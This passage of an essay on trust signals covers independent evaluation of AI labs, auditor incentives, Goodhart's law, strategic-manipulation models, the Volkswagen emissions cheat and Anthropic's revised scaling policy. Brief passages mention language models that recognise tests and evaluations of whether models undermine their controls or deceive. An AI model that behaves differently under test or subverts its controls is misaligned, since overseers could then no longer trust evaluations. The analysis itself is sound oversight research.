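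Another objection is that the teams are too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Sampling partly answers this objection, because auditors don't have to read everything as long as the company can't predict what they will read. In Gujarat, the engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings. But sampling is much more likely to find common problems than a fault that appears in a single training run.

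### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat do under the usual system. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These rules would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator may still soften its findings to keep its access or be invited back.

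The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but a harsh report could still damage a valuable partnership.

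Anthropic is also discussing trial projects that nonprofits would fund themselves. This would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but it would limit the work to what donors will support. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

An assessor's role can also overlap with a contractor's. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but an outsider should not give it the same weight as an independent audit.

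Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is more accurate about access than about independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Another way to protect auditors, modeled on Gujarat's reform, would be for AI companies to pay into a common fund that an outside body uses to hire and assign evaluators. Random yearly assignment would be difficult because there are so few qualified teams, and each needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, such as when financial auditors have to learn a client's books.

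### Who decides what the public learns

The companies object to full disclosure mainly because they want to keep some information secret. Anthropic says that some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both worried about evaluators taking trade secrets to competitors. Its sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, even though their chief executives had promised independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

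Under the terms announced on 15 October, Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing. It can require METR to remove information in a few categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that does narrower reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

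Apollo Research will publish two reports on OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

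The right to report these limits is a reasonable compromise between secrecy and disclosure. A reader who knows that an auditor could not examine one stage of training will not mistake the auditor's silence about it for a clean result. But if OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, readers must take Apollo Research's word for it. A source told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks can include what companies regard as crucial intellectual property, and that this can lead to arguments and redactions.

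Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a safeguard against leaks, but it could make evaluators less independent, because an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an organisation can work with competitors, though it may have to use separate teams.

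### Who checks the auditors

Each of these agreements defines its own task. Apollo Research will examine a few specific claims about selected models, such as whether training rewarded them for undermining their controls. Transluce has six weeks to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If OpenAI later describes its models as "independently assessed", customers may assume the assessment covered everything that matters to them, as visitors did with TRUSTe's seal.

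None of the published terms provides for rechecks like those in Gujarat, but a second team could repeat a random part of the first team's work without the first team knowing which part. Overlapping audits could have a similar effect. METR and Apollo Research will both look for misbehaviour that arose during training at OpenAI. If they examine the same models, each could expose what the other missed.

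Governments can also keep track of auditors. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. Buyers could consult such a register, but like TRUSTe's complaints system, it would achieve little unless someone investigated the reports.

The consequences of a failed audit are even less clear. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit like this gives a developer a reason to be careful, but it does not penalise an evaluator who misses a serious problem.

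Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. This would discourage careless approval, but small nonprofits might be unable to bear the risk and leave the work to large firms such as Accenture. As a milder measure, he suggested making certifiers publish the complaints they receive. For AI audits, companies and evaluators could publish a list of incidents that came to light after an audit and state whether the auditors had access to the relevant records.

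## How requiring a signal changes what it shows

A company's list of past incidents is useful evidence as long as little depends on its length. If customers start to favour the company with the shortest list, companies have a reason to investigate less and to classify fewer problems as incidents, so the lists get shorter without anyone becoming safer. Rosenstock calls this problem gamification. People's knowledge of how a signal affects rewards can weaken the link between the signal and what it stands for.

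### Goodhart's law

The best-known description of the problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law is only a rule of thumb. Raising the prize for a race, for example, doesn't make a stopwatch a worse guide to who runs fastest. In Spence's model of schooling, ability alone determines how hard schooling is, so a diploma can remain informative even if employers pay graduates more, provided that they also require more schooling. To predict when a signal will lose its meaning, we need to know what affects how easily people can produce it, besides the quality it is supposed to show.

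### Differences in gaming skill

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, suggest that the missing factor is skill at gaming. In their model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in how easily they can raise that action to impress someone. As the stakes rise, what people do reveals more about their gaming skill and less about their natural action.

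A simplified score, which is an illustration and not their model, shows the effect:

$$x = \eta + s\gamma.$$

Here $\eta$ is the quality the receiver cares about, $\gamma$ is gaming skill, and $s$ is the stakes. If quality and skill are independent and have equal variance, quality accounts for $1/(1+s^2)$ of the variance in scores. The last two columns of the table assume that both are normally distributed, and give averages for the top-scoring 10% of people, in standard deviations above the general average.

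| Stakes ($s$) | Share of variance due to quality | Average quality of the top tenth | Average gaming skill of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.78 | 1.57 |

When the stakes are 2, a college that admits the top tenth gets students who stand out much more for their test preparation than for their ability. This happens because students differ in how well they can game the test. If they were all equally good at it, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same.

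In the leading example of Frankel and Kartik's own model, the sender chooses $x$ to maximise

$$s\,\hat\eta(x) - \frac{(x-\eta)^2}{\gamma},$$

where $\hat\eta(x)$ is the receiver's estimate of quality. If that estimate rises by $b$ for each extra point, the sender does best to add $sb\gamma/2$ points. But receivers who know about the gaming give each point less weight, so $b$ falls as the stakes rise, which makes gaming less rewarding. With bell curves of variance 1, the share of variance due to quality falls to 80%, 50% and 20% when the stakes reach 1.25, 4 and 20. If receivers took every score at face value, stakes of 1, 2 and 4 would be enough. Scepticism slows the loss of information without stopping it.

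The model also implies that one receiver's use of a signal can make it less informative for another. If landlords and employers begin to check the credit records that a bank already uses to judge borrowers, people have more to gain from improving those records artificially, and the bank may learn less from them.

### Evidence from school tests

Schools can raise their average scores without teaching anyone better, because the average depends on who takes the test. González, Cuesta and Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Distorted Quality Signals in School Markets*, found that low-performing students in Chile were underrepresented on test days, which distorted what parents could learn about schools. In a hypothetical school, 80 pupils would average 260 points and the other 20 would average 200. The school's average would be 248 if everyone took the test, but about 253 if half of the weaker group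 stayed home.

Higher stakes can also make a test more informative. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either to help assess their school or to apply to the country's top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider when admission depended on the result, as one would expect if richer students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted students' college results better than the low-stakes scores did.

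One possible explanation is that the skills and resources that help someone prepare for an exam also help at university. Another is that some able students don't try hard on a test that doesn't affect them, so raising the stakes makes the scores less noisy. In either case, higher stakes help a university that wants to predict grades, but may not help one that wants to find talented students who had little support. Whether a trait counts as skill at gaming the signal or as part of the quality being measured depends on what the receiver needs.

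### Giving the score less weight

A receiver can reduce gaming by making less depend on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2022) conclude in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that decision makers should commit to using manipulable data less than the data seem to justify.

Suppose a bank finds from old records that borrowers who score 10 points above average are also 10 points more creditworthy, so it gives the score a weight of 1. Borrowers respond by opening and closing accounts to raise their scores, and some are better at this than others. In Frankel and Kartik's example, quality and gaming skill are independent and vary by the same amount across borrowers, and a borrower's gaming is proportional to the weight. When the bank re-estimates the weight from new data, it gets 0.5. Borrowers game less at that weight, so the next estimate is 0.8. The one after that is 0.61, and the weight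 eventually settles at about 0.68.

At 0.68 the bank is making the best use of the data it receives, so it seems to have no reason to change anything. But it could get better data by caring less about them. If the bank corrects for the average amount of gaming and both variances are 1, its average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
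| 0 (ignoring it) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (where re-estimation settles) | 0.32 |
| 1 (from the old records) | 1.00 |

Using the weight from the old records is as bad as ignoring the score. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 helps because it reduces gaming, which makes every score more informative, while a slightly wrong weight does very little harm.

The bank's promise works only if borrowers believe it. At a weight of 0.59, borrowers game less, so their scores would justify a weight of 0.74. The bank is then tempted to use the higher weight, and borrowers who expect this will keep gaming. A bank with many competitors can hardly resist, because a rival that used the data fully would make better loans. Google can more easily commit to giving less weight to the parts of a web page that owners manipulate, because those owners care so much about Google's ranking in particular.

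In the model of *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), an intermediary can help with this problem by combining several features of a person into one score, as credit-scoring companies do. The receiver prefers the score to seeing all the features. A bank that never sees a borrower's separate features can't go back on a promise to give one of them little weight.

The advice has other limits. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that add a fixed amount per point, and they assume that gaming produces nothing useful. If the receiver also values gaming skill, the best weight can be higher than the one where re-estimation would settle, rather than lower. In the bank example, this happens when gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of what the bank wants to predict. The advice also requires some idea of which features people can manipulate. A lender might give relatively more weight to the length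 of a borrower's credit history than to the share of their credit limit in use, since borrowers can lower that share by paying off a card.

### Setting the pass mark with cheating in mind

A regulator that must approve or reject a product can plan for cheating when it designs the test. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study tests whose inputs a manufacturer can secretly falsify, at a cost that grows with the size of the falsification. The best test in their model has a stricter pass mark than the real standard and relies on some makers of good products to cheat.

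For example, suppose the law limits a car's emissions to 100 units. Approval is worth $20 million to the manufacturer, and faking each unit of reduction costs it $1 million. With a pass mark of 100, the maker of any car that emits between 100 and 120 units gains by faking a pass. With a pass mark of 80, a car that emits 105 would need 25 units of faking, which would cost $25 million, more than approval is worth. A car that emits 95 needs only 15, so its maker cheats and gets approval. Every approved car then meets the legal limit, although many passed dishonestly. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification.

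When faking is cheaper, even the strictest pass mark, a reading of zero, may not deter everyone. If faking costs $150,000 per unit, the maker of a car that emits 110 could fake a reading of zero for $16.5 million. Approval is worth $20 million, so the maker would gain $3.5 million. The regulator can still deter this by approving such cars 17.5% of the time when their makers don't cheat, because that chance is also worth $3.5 million on average. The regulator then approves about one in six of these cars instead of all of them.

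A lottery for dirty cars would be hard to defend in public, and the regulator needs a good estimate of what faking costs. The stricter pass mark also hurts honest manufacturers. One that builds a car emitting 95 units and refuses to cheat will fail, while a competitor that cheats with the same car passes. This is a serious problem if the test is meant to identify manufacturers the public can trust, though it matters little if the regulator wants only clean air.

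A tester who can detect how much someone has falsified can also lower the value of a result in proportion to the falsification. This works best when the test has several grades, because a pass-fail result leaves little room for gradual penalties. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that if falsifying takes no money or effort, detection is the only way for the receiver to learn anything useful.

### Rewarding what causes the quality

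Requiring a signal can do good if people have to improve to show it. For example, a hospital could require every infusion pump to have a separate mechanical part that stops the motor at a set speed. A supplier who adds the part only to win the contract still delivers a safer pump. If the hospital required a longer safety brochure instead, the supplier could comply without making the pump any safer.

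*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming by comparing people's average quality before and after they respond to a rule. If the average rises, the rule counts as encouraging improvement, and otherwise as encouraging gaming. A rule can therefore count as encouraging improvement even if one applicant in ten becomes much better and the rest only polish their résumés.

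Their running example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Contributing may make people better programmers, in which case the policy produces more skilled applicants. Or skilled programmers may be more inclined to contribute, in which case applicants will spend time contributing without becoming better programmers. Both explanations predict the same correlation between contributing and skill in the company's past data, so the company can't tell from that correlation which is true.

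A signal that doesn't cause the quality it indicates can still encourage people to improve that quality, if improving is the easiest way to raise the signal. Suppose applicants can gain 10 points on a coding test through 20 hours of practice or 30 hours of memorising old questions. Most will practise, so the test makes them better programmers even though the score itself has no effect on skill. If someone then posts the questions online and memorising takes only 5 hours, the test mainly encourages memorising.

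Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal relationships among the features. Common sense is an unreliable guide to these relationships. They cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality may not make them more productive, even though it sounds plausible that it would. The software company could run an experiment by paying a random half of its trainees to contribute to open-source projects and comparing both groups' skills a year later. The experiment would take time, and its results may not apply to people who contribute only to get hired.

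Treating every response to a rule as gaming also makes rules too strict, so they turn away people who have really improved. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) therefore proposes a learning method that accounts for how people change their features in response to the rule and how some of those changes alter the true outcome.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen got its diesel cars through a required emissions test by programming them to detect when they were being tested. For certification in the United States, cars run on rollers in a laboratory and follow a published schedule of speeds. Manufacturers do most of this testing themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audits their data and repeats some of the tests.

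In a September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA said that Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test but less well on the road, where the car emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on how it was driven. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges, which by then involved about 590,000 cars, and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

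The Volkswagen case differs from the false audits in Gujarat, where auditors reported readings they had not honestly taken. An honest engineer who followed the official procedure on a Volkswagen would have measured low emissions and reported them correctly. Paying the engineer better or assigning one at random would not have changed the result.

The deception came to light because researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from cars driven on ordinary roads, where the cars could not detect that they were being tested. The researchers were not looking for cheating, but in 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times.

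Regulators then made their tests less predictable. The EPA told manufacturers that it would also test cars under other driving conditions, but declined to say which. Since September 2017, the European Union has required road tests for new types of car. Road measurements vary with traffic, weather and the driver. At first, the EU allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A test that is harder to recognise may therefore be less exact, and a lenient limit lets some cars with mediocre emissions pass.

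### Secret and random tests

A tester can keep secret what it measures, or it can announce what it measures and keep only the specific test cases secret. The second approach burdens honest senders much less. For example, students who know the syllabus but not the exam questions can still prepare properly.

Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics, an exam has ten questions on different topics, and the pass mark is seven. If the topics are known in advance, a student can pass after studying only those ten. If the examiner draws them at random, a student who has studied only ten topics has almost no chance of passing. But a student who knows 80 of the 100 topics, and would always pass an exam on the whole syllabus, fails about 11% of the time through bad luck. With 40 questions and the same pass mark of 70%, that student fails only about 1% of the time. Asking more questions therefore makes good students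 less likely to fail by chance, but it also makes the exam longer.

Randomising a test keeps it from being recognised only if it varies whatever gives the test away. If an inspector arrives on random days but always in the same van, the factory can recognise the van and prepare. Software that also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel would still have detected a laboratory test run at varying speeds. Evaluators face the same problem with language models that recognise tests. Measuring ordinary use avoids this problem, but the tester may wait a long time for a rare situation to occur.

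Secret questions also become less secret with use. Each person who takes the test learns some of them and can pass them on, so the examiner needs a steady supply of new ones. If only some people get the old questions, secrecy makes scores a worse measure of quality because it increases the differences in gaming skill. In the simplified score above, with stakes of 1, halving the spread of gaming skill raises the share of variance due to quality from 50% to 80%. Giving everyone free practice papers could therefore protect an exam better than secrecy that wealthy families can pay to get around.

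The case against keeping the criteria themselves secret is stronger. People can't improve in response to a rule they don't know, so secrecy loses the benefit that Miller and colleagues hope for. It also makes a tester's mistakes and favouritism harder to discover, and an applicant wrongly rejected under a secret rule can't point out the error. EU data protection law gives people some protection by requiring organisations to provide meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

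Randomness can help even when everyone knows the criteria. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer on how randomised rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort. If a call centre pays a bonus for speed, its staff may rush their calls. If it instead announces that a random draw at the end of the month will decide whether the bonus depends on speed or the number of problems solved, staff have a reason to attend to both. Staff who dislike risk may want higher pay in return, since someone excellent at one task and average at the other could miss the bonus by chance.

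## Choosing which signals to require

A hospital buying pumps or a regulator licensing AI systems must choose which signals to require before it sees how suppliers respond. It needs to estimate how many untrustworthy suppliers will still manage to show each signal once contracts depend on it, and how much the signal will cost trustworthy suppliers. A signal that is almost impossible to fake can still be a poor choice if it costs too much.

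### A pledge, an audit and a deep inspection

Suppose again that 60% of senders are trustworthy. Accepting a trustworthy sender is worth 10, accepting an untrustworthy one is worth −20, and turning a sender away is worth 0. Accepting everyone would lose 2 per sender on average, so a receiver with no other evidence should turn everyone away.

If the receiver accepts only senders who show a certain signal, the average value per sender is

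$$V = p\,t\,(G-c) - (1-p)\,f\,(L+c).$$

As before, $p$ is the share of senders who are trustworthy, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of trustworthy and untrustworthy senders who show the signal. $G$ is the gain of 10, $L$ is the loss of 20, and $c$ is the cost of showing the signal, whoever pays it. Senders who fail to show it pay nothing.

| Requirement | Trustworthy senders who pass | Untrustworthy senders who pass | Cost for each sender who passes | Value per sender |
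|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free pledge | 95% | 90% | 0 | 0 (the receiver still turns everyone away) |
| Audit | 90% | 10% | 2 | 3.44 |
| Deep inspection | 95% | 1% | 6 | 2.18 |
| The same audit after mimics adapt | 90% | 40% | 2 | 0.80 |

The pledge is free but worthless, because it raises the chance that a sender is trustworthy only from 60% to 61%, and with these stakes the receiver needs at least 67% to justify trusting the sender.

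The inspection is much harder to fake than the audit, but it is worth less. Out of 100 senders, it keeps out 3.6 more untrustworthy ones, which saves 72, and lets in three more trustworthy ones, which brings in 30. These gains total 102, but the inspection costs 228 more than the audit.

The inspection becomes the better choice if the loss from accepting an untrustworthy sender is more than about 55 instead of 20, if the inspection's cost falls below about 3.8, or if more than 24% of untrustworthy senders can pass the audit. To choose between the two, the receiver therefore needs only a good idea of whether $f$ is above or below about a quarter.

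Requiring both the audit and the inspection would be worth only 0.88, if passing one doesn't affect an untrustworthy sender's chance of passing the other. Senders would pay for the inspection even though the audit had already removed most of the mimics. Requiring both is the best choice only when accepting an untrustworthy sender causes a loss of more than about 380.

A receiver who doesn't pay for the signal has a reason to ask for too much. Before costs, the inspection is worth 5.62 and the audit 4.60, so a regulator that ignores what suppliers pay will prefer the inspection. A hospital is less likely to make this mistake, because suppliers will add the cost to their prices.

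The last row of the table shows why the receiver should use the pass rate it expects after mimics have adapted. If the share of mimics who pass the audit rises from 10% to 40%, the audit's value falls from 3.44 to 0.80 per sender, and at 49% it is zero. A receiver who expects this should choose the inspection from the start, or pay for rechecks that keep the audit strict. Keeping the pass rate at 10% instead of 40% is worth up to 2.64 per sender.

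### Why expense is not enough

Published advice on trust signals often recommends costly ones. To test that advice, suppose that being trusted is worth $b_T$ to a trustworthy sender and $b_M$ to a mimic, and that showing the signal costs them $c_T$ and $c_M$. Trustworthy senders show it and mimics don't if $b_T > c_T$ and $b_M < c_M$. Together, these conditions imply that

$$c_M - c_T > b_M - b_T.$$

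The differential cost must therefore be larger than the mimic's extra gain from being trusted. In the simple trust game at the start, a mimic gains 2 and a trustworthy sender gains 1, so the difference between the signal's cost to the mimic and its cost to the trustworthy sender must be more than 1. A signal that costs both the same cannot meet this condition, however high the cost.

Liao and Sundar turn their three conditions for a warranted cue into a checklist for developers: the cue should be truthful, be relevant and have about the right effect on users' trust. Because measuring users' trust is expensive, they suggest a shortcut for the last condition. A cue will probably meet it if users are able and motivated to examine the cue carefully, or if the cue doesn't trigger a misleading rule of thumb.

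They apply the checklist to HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends those diagnoses to their doctors. An explanation of which symptoms led to a diagnosis is a good cue for a doctor, who can judge the reasoning. A patient may take any explanation as a sign of competence, so doctors' ratings of the app's diagnoses are a better cue for patients. Anyone who requires a signal should therefore consider who will read it.

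A receiver can investigate a cue's relevance and its effect on users. Truthfulness is harder to check, because the receiver is often trying to find out whether the developer is honest. Liao and Sundar propose that the industry should favour "expensive" cues. They borrow the idea from costly signalling theory but define expense as any investment, including time and infrastructure, that a developer must make to present the cue believably. This definition does not distinguish between good and bad senders.

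Liao and Sundar classify two features of HealthChecker as expensive to build: doctors' ratings and a function that lets patients choose which personal information to provide. A developer with a bad diagnostic model can build the function as easily as one with a good model. The ratings are harder for that developer to turn to its advantage, because doctors who check a bad model's diagnoses will rate them poorly.

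A receiver who judges signals by how much effort they take can also undervalue the easy ones. Liao and Sundar place accuracy figures among the easier signals to produce, since a developer can copy them from its own tests. If a hospital instead measures accuracy on cases it has kept secret, a good developer still needs very little effort, while a bad one has no easy way to get a high score.

Liao and Sundar worry that expensive cues could push out smaller companies. In the worked example, suppose a third of the trustworthy senders who would pass the audit are small firms that can't afford the fee. The share of trustworthy senders who pass falls from 90% to 60%, and the audit's value falls from 3.44 to 2.00 because the receiver loses many good suppliers. Paying the fee for small firms would be sensible here, since accepting a trustworthy one is worth 10 and its audit costs 2.

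### Four kinds of cost

In a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examined how governments and companies can use costly signals to show their intentions in AI. They define a signal as costly if the sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm by backing down, and they list four types of cost.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Quek (2020) derived these types by asking whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

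| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on keeping one's word? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing requirements, large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools to account for the use of AI chips |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | Public commitments to test models |
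| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, a sender that keeps its word recovers some of the cost | More interpretable models, commitments to help develop standards |

CSET defines a costly signal as one that carries a cost if the sender backs down. That definition covers tied hands and reducible costs but not sunk costs or installment costs, which the sender incurs whether or not it backs down.

Suppose that winning a contract is worth 100 to an honest supplier and 200 to one that plans to cheat. A non-refundable fee would have to exceed 200 to deter the cheat, but the honest supplier won't pay more than 100. The buyer could instead ask for a deposit of 260 for one year and keep it if the supplier cheats. If the buyer discovers 80% of cheating, the cheat expects to lose 208, more than the 200 it would gain. At an interest rate of 5%, the honest supplier loses only 13 in interest.

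The required deposit depends on how much cheating the buyer discovers. If the buyer discovers only 10% of it, the deposit must be 2,080 for the cheat to expect the same loss. The honest supplier would then give up 104 in interest, which is more than the contract is worth to it. Honest suppliers also find the scheme less attractive if the buyer sometimes keeps deposits by mistake.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar conclusion about states. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk-cost and installment-cost signals work badly because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from appearing harmless until it has the advantage. An aggressive state would therefore send the same signals and attack later.

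Reducible costs look more promising to Patell and Guest. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its commitment. But the gain from overwhelming military power could exceed any deposit a government would accept. Patell and Guest also consider making the harmful action impossible, for example with AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. This would be close to an index, but nobody knows how to build such systems, and rivals would have to verify that no secret system existed.

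A sunk cost such as a fee can still be a useful signal of trustworthiness if trustworthy senders gain more from being trusted than mimics do. This was probably true of website certificates when they cost money. But dubious sites had more to gain from TRUSTe's seals than trustworthy sites did.

By the same analysis, some of CSET's examples are more useful than others. A licence fee is only a cost, but the review that comes with a licence can be harder for careless developers to pass. Investing in interpretable models may pay for itself by making faults easier to find and fix. But a company can get that benefit and still break its promises to the public, so the investment counts as reducible only if the company has to behave well to recover it.

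Receivers may not make these distinctions. Quek told 1,707 American adults how much a threat of war had cost a country, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked how likely the country was to carry it out. Each participant saw one type of cost and one amount. The table shows their average ratings, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
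| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When costs were low, only reducible costs made a threat more credible. A high sunk cost also raised credibility, although it gave the country no extra reason to carry out its threat, so a mimic with enough money could exploit this.

The experiment measured what people believe, not which senders keep their word, and it tested threats, which differ from promises to behave well. Wording also affected the ratings. With a cost of 0, the four types are logically the same, but their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

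### Making good behaviour the easiest response

Rosenstock recommends demands that companies can meet most easily by behaving well, because faking the signal then takes more work than earning it. Such demands are hard to find. In a well-known story she cites, a colonial government in India tried to reduce the number of cobras by offering a bounty for dead ones. The government assumed that hunting was the easiest way to get a dead cobra, but people began breeding them.

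One of Rosenstock's suggestions is to look for signals that companies already produce in their work. A pump maker, for example, needs repair records to run its business. An honest maker can show a hospital ten years of them at almost no extra cost, while a dishonest one would have to invent thousands of entries that agree with its customers' own records. Such signals are easier to introduce than new ones, but she notes that relying on them greatly limits the options. A hospital that accepts only old records will exclude new companies, which have none.

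Rosenstock also warns against relying on a single measure. Suppose 95% of trustworthy senders and 40% of untrustworthy ones can show a free signal. Requiring it is worth 2.50 in the worked example. Requiring three such signals is worth 4.63 if each takes a different trick to fake, because only 6.4% of untrustworthy senders would manage all three, compared with 86% of trustworthy ones. If one trick is enough to fake all three, the second and third signals keep out no more mimics and may turn away some trustworthy senders.

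This suggests that several inexpensive checks can be better than either the audit or the inspection, even though combining those two expensive checks wasted money. A hospital might combine repair records, a short secret test and calls to three randomly chosen customers.

Rosenstock points out that the people who want a signal may not have the power to demand it. A large company can ignore one small clinic but is less likely to ignore a hundred that agree on the same conditions. Shared conditions would also save the company from preparing different evidence for each clinic.

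A common requirement can also help companies that want to behave well. Rosenstock cites Amanda Askell and colleagues' argument that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs more. Each may cut corners because it fears that others will. If every customer asks for the same proof of careful testing, a developer that tests carefully no longer loses business to one that doesn't.

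### Voluntary pledges by AI companies

An untrustworthy company can make a public pledge almost as easily as a trustworthy one. Any later penalty for breaking it depends on whether outsiders can recognise the breach and whether they act on it. Rosenstock observes that every company would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight commitments that the White House had obtained from 2023 onwards, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was a little over 50%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

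A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since the company may protect its weights without describing how. But customers usually have only the public evidence, so they can't tell whether it kept the promise. The study also doesn't show how companies that never signed would have scored, so we can't say how much a signature should change anyone's opinion of a company.

Anthropic's pledge to pause, part of the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in September 2023, was more specific than most. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advance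 faster than its safeguards.

Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

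*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee, says that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy even said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

On this account, the policy contained an honest warning, but many people took the pledge for something stronger. Their mistake resembles that of website visitors who read too much into the padlock. If a company can withdraw a promise instead of breaking it, the promise mainly shows what the company intends at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision can improve a policy, but customers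 then have to keep checking what the company currently promises.

The removal is not evidence that the original pledge was a lie. Patell and Guest use "type shift" to describe a signal that fails because the sender's aims or the people in charge change after it is sent. Anthropic's stated reasons point to a change in its circumstances instead, but the effect on outsiders is similar. A receiver who needs protection for several years should ask for a signal that the sender has to keep renewing, such as a yearly audit.

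The new policy replaces the pledge with other evidence, including a safety roadmap and externally reviewed reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2026) says it wants to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Published reasoning can be more informative than a promise if outsiders can check it. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is giving up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable itself.

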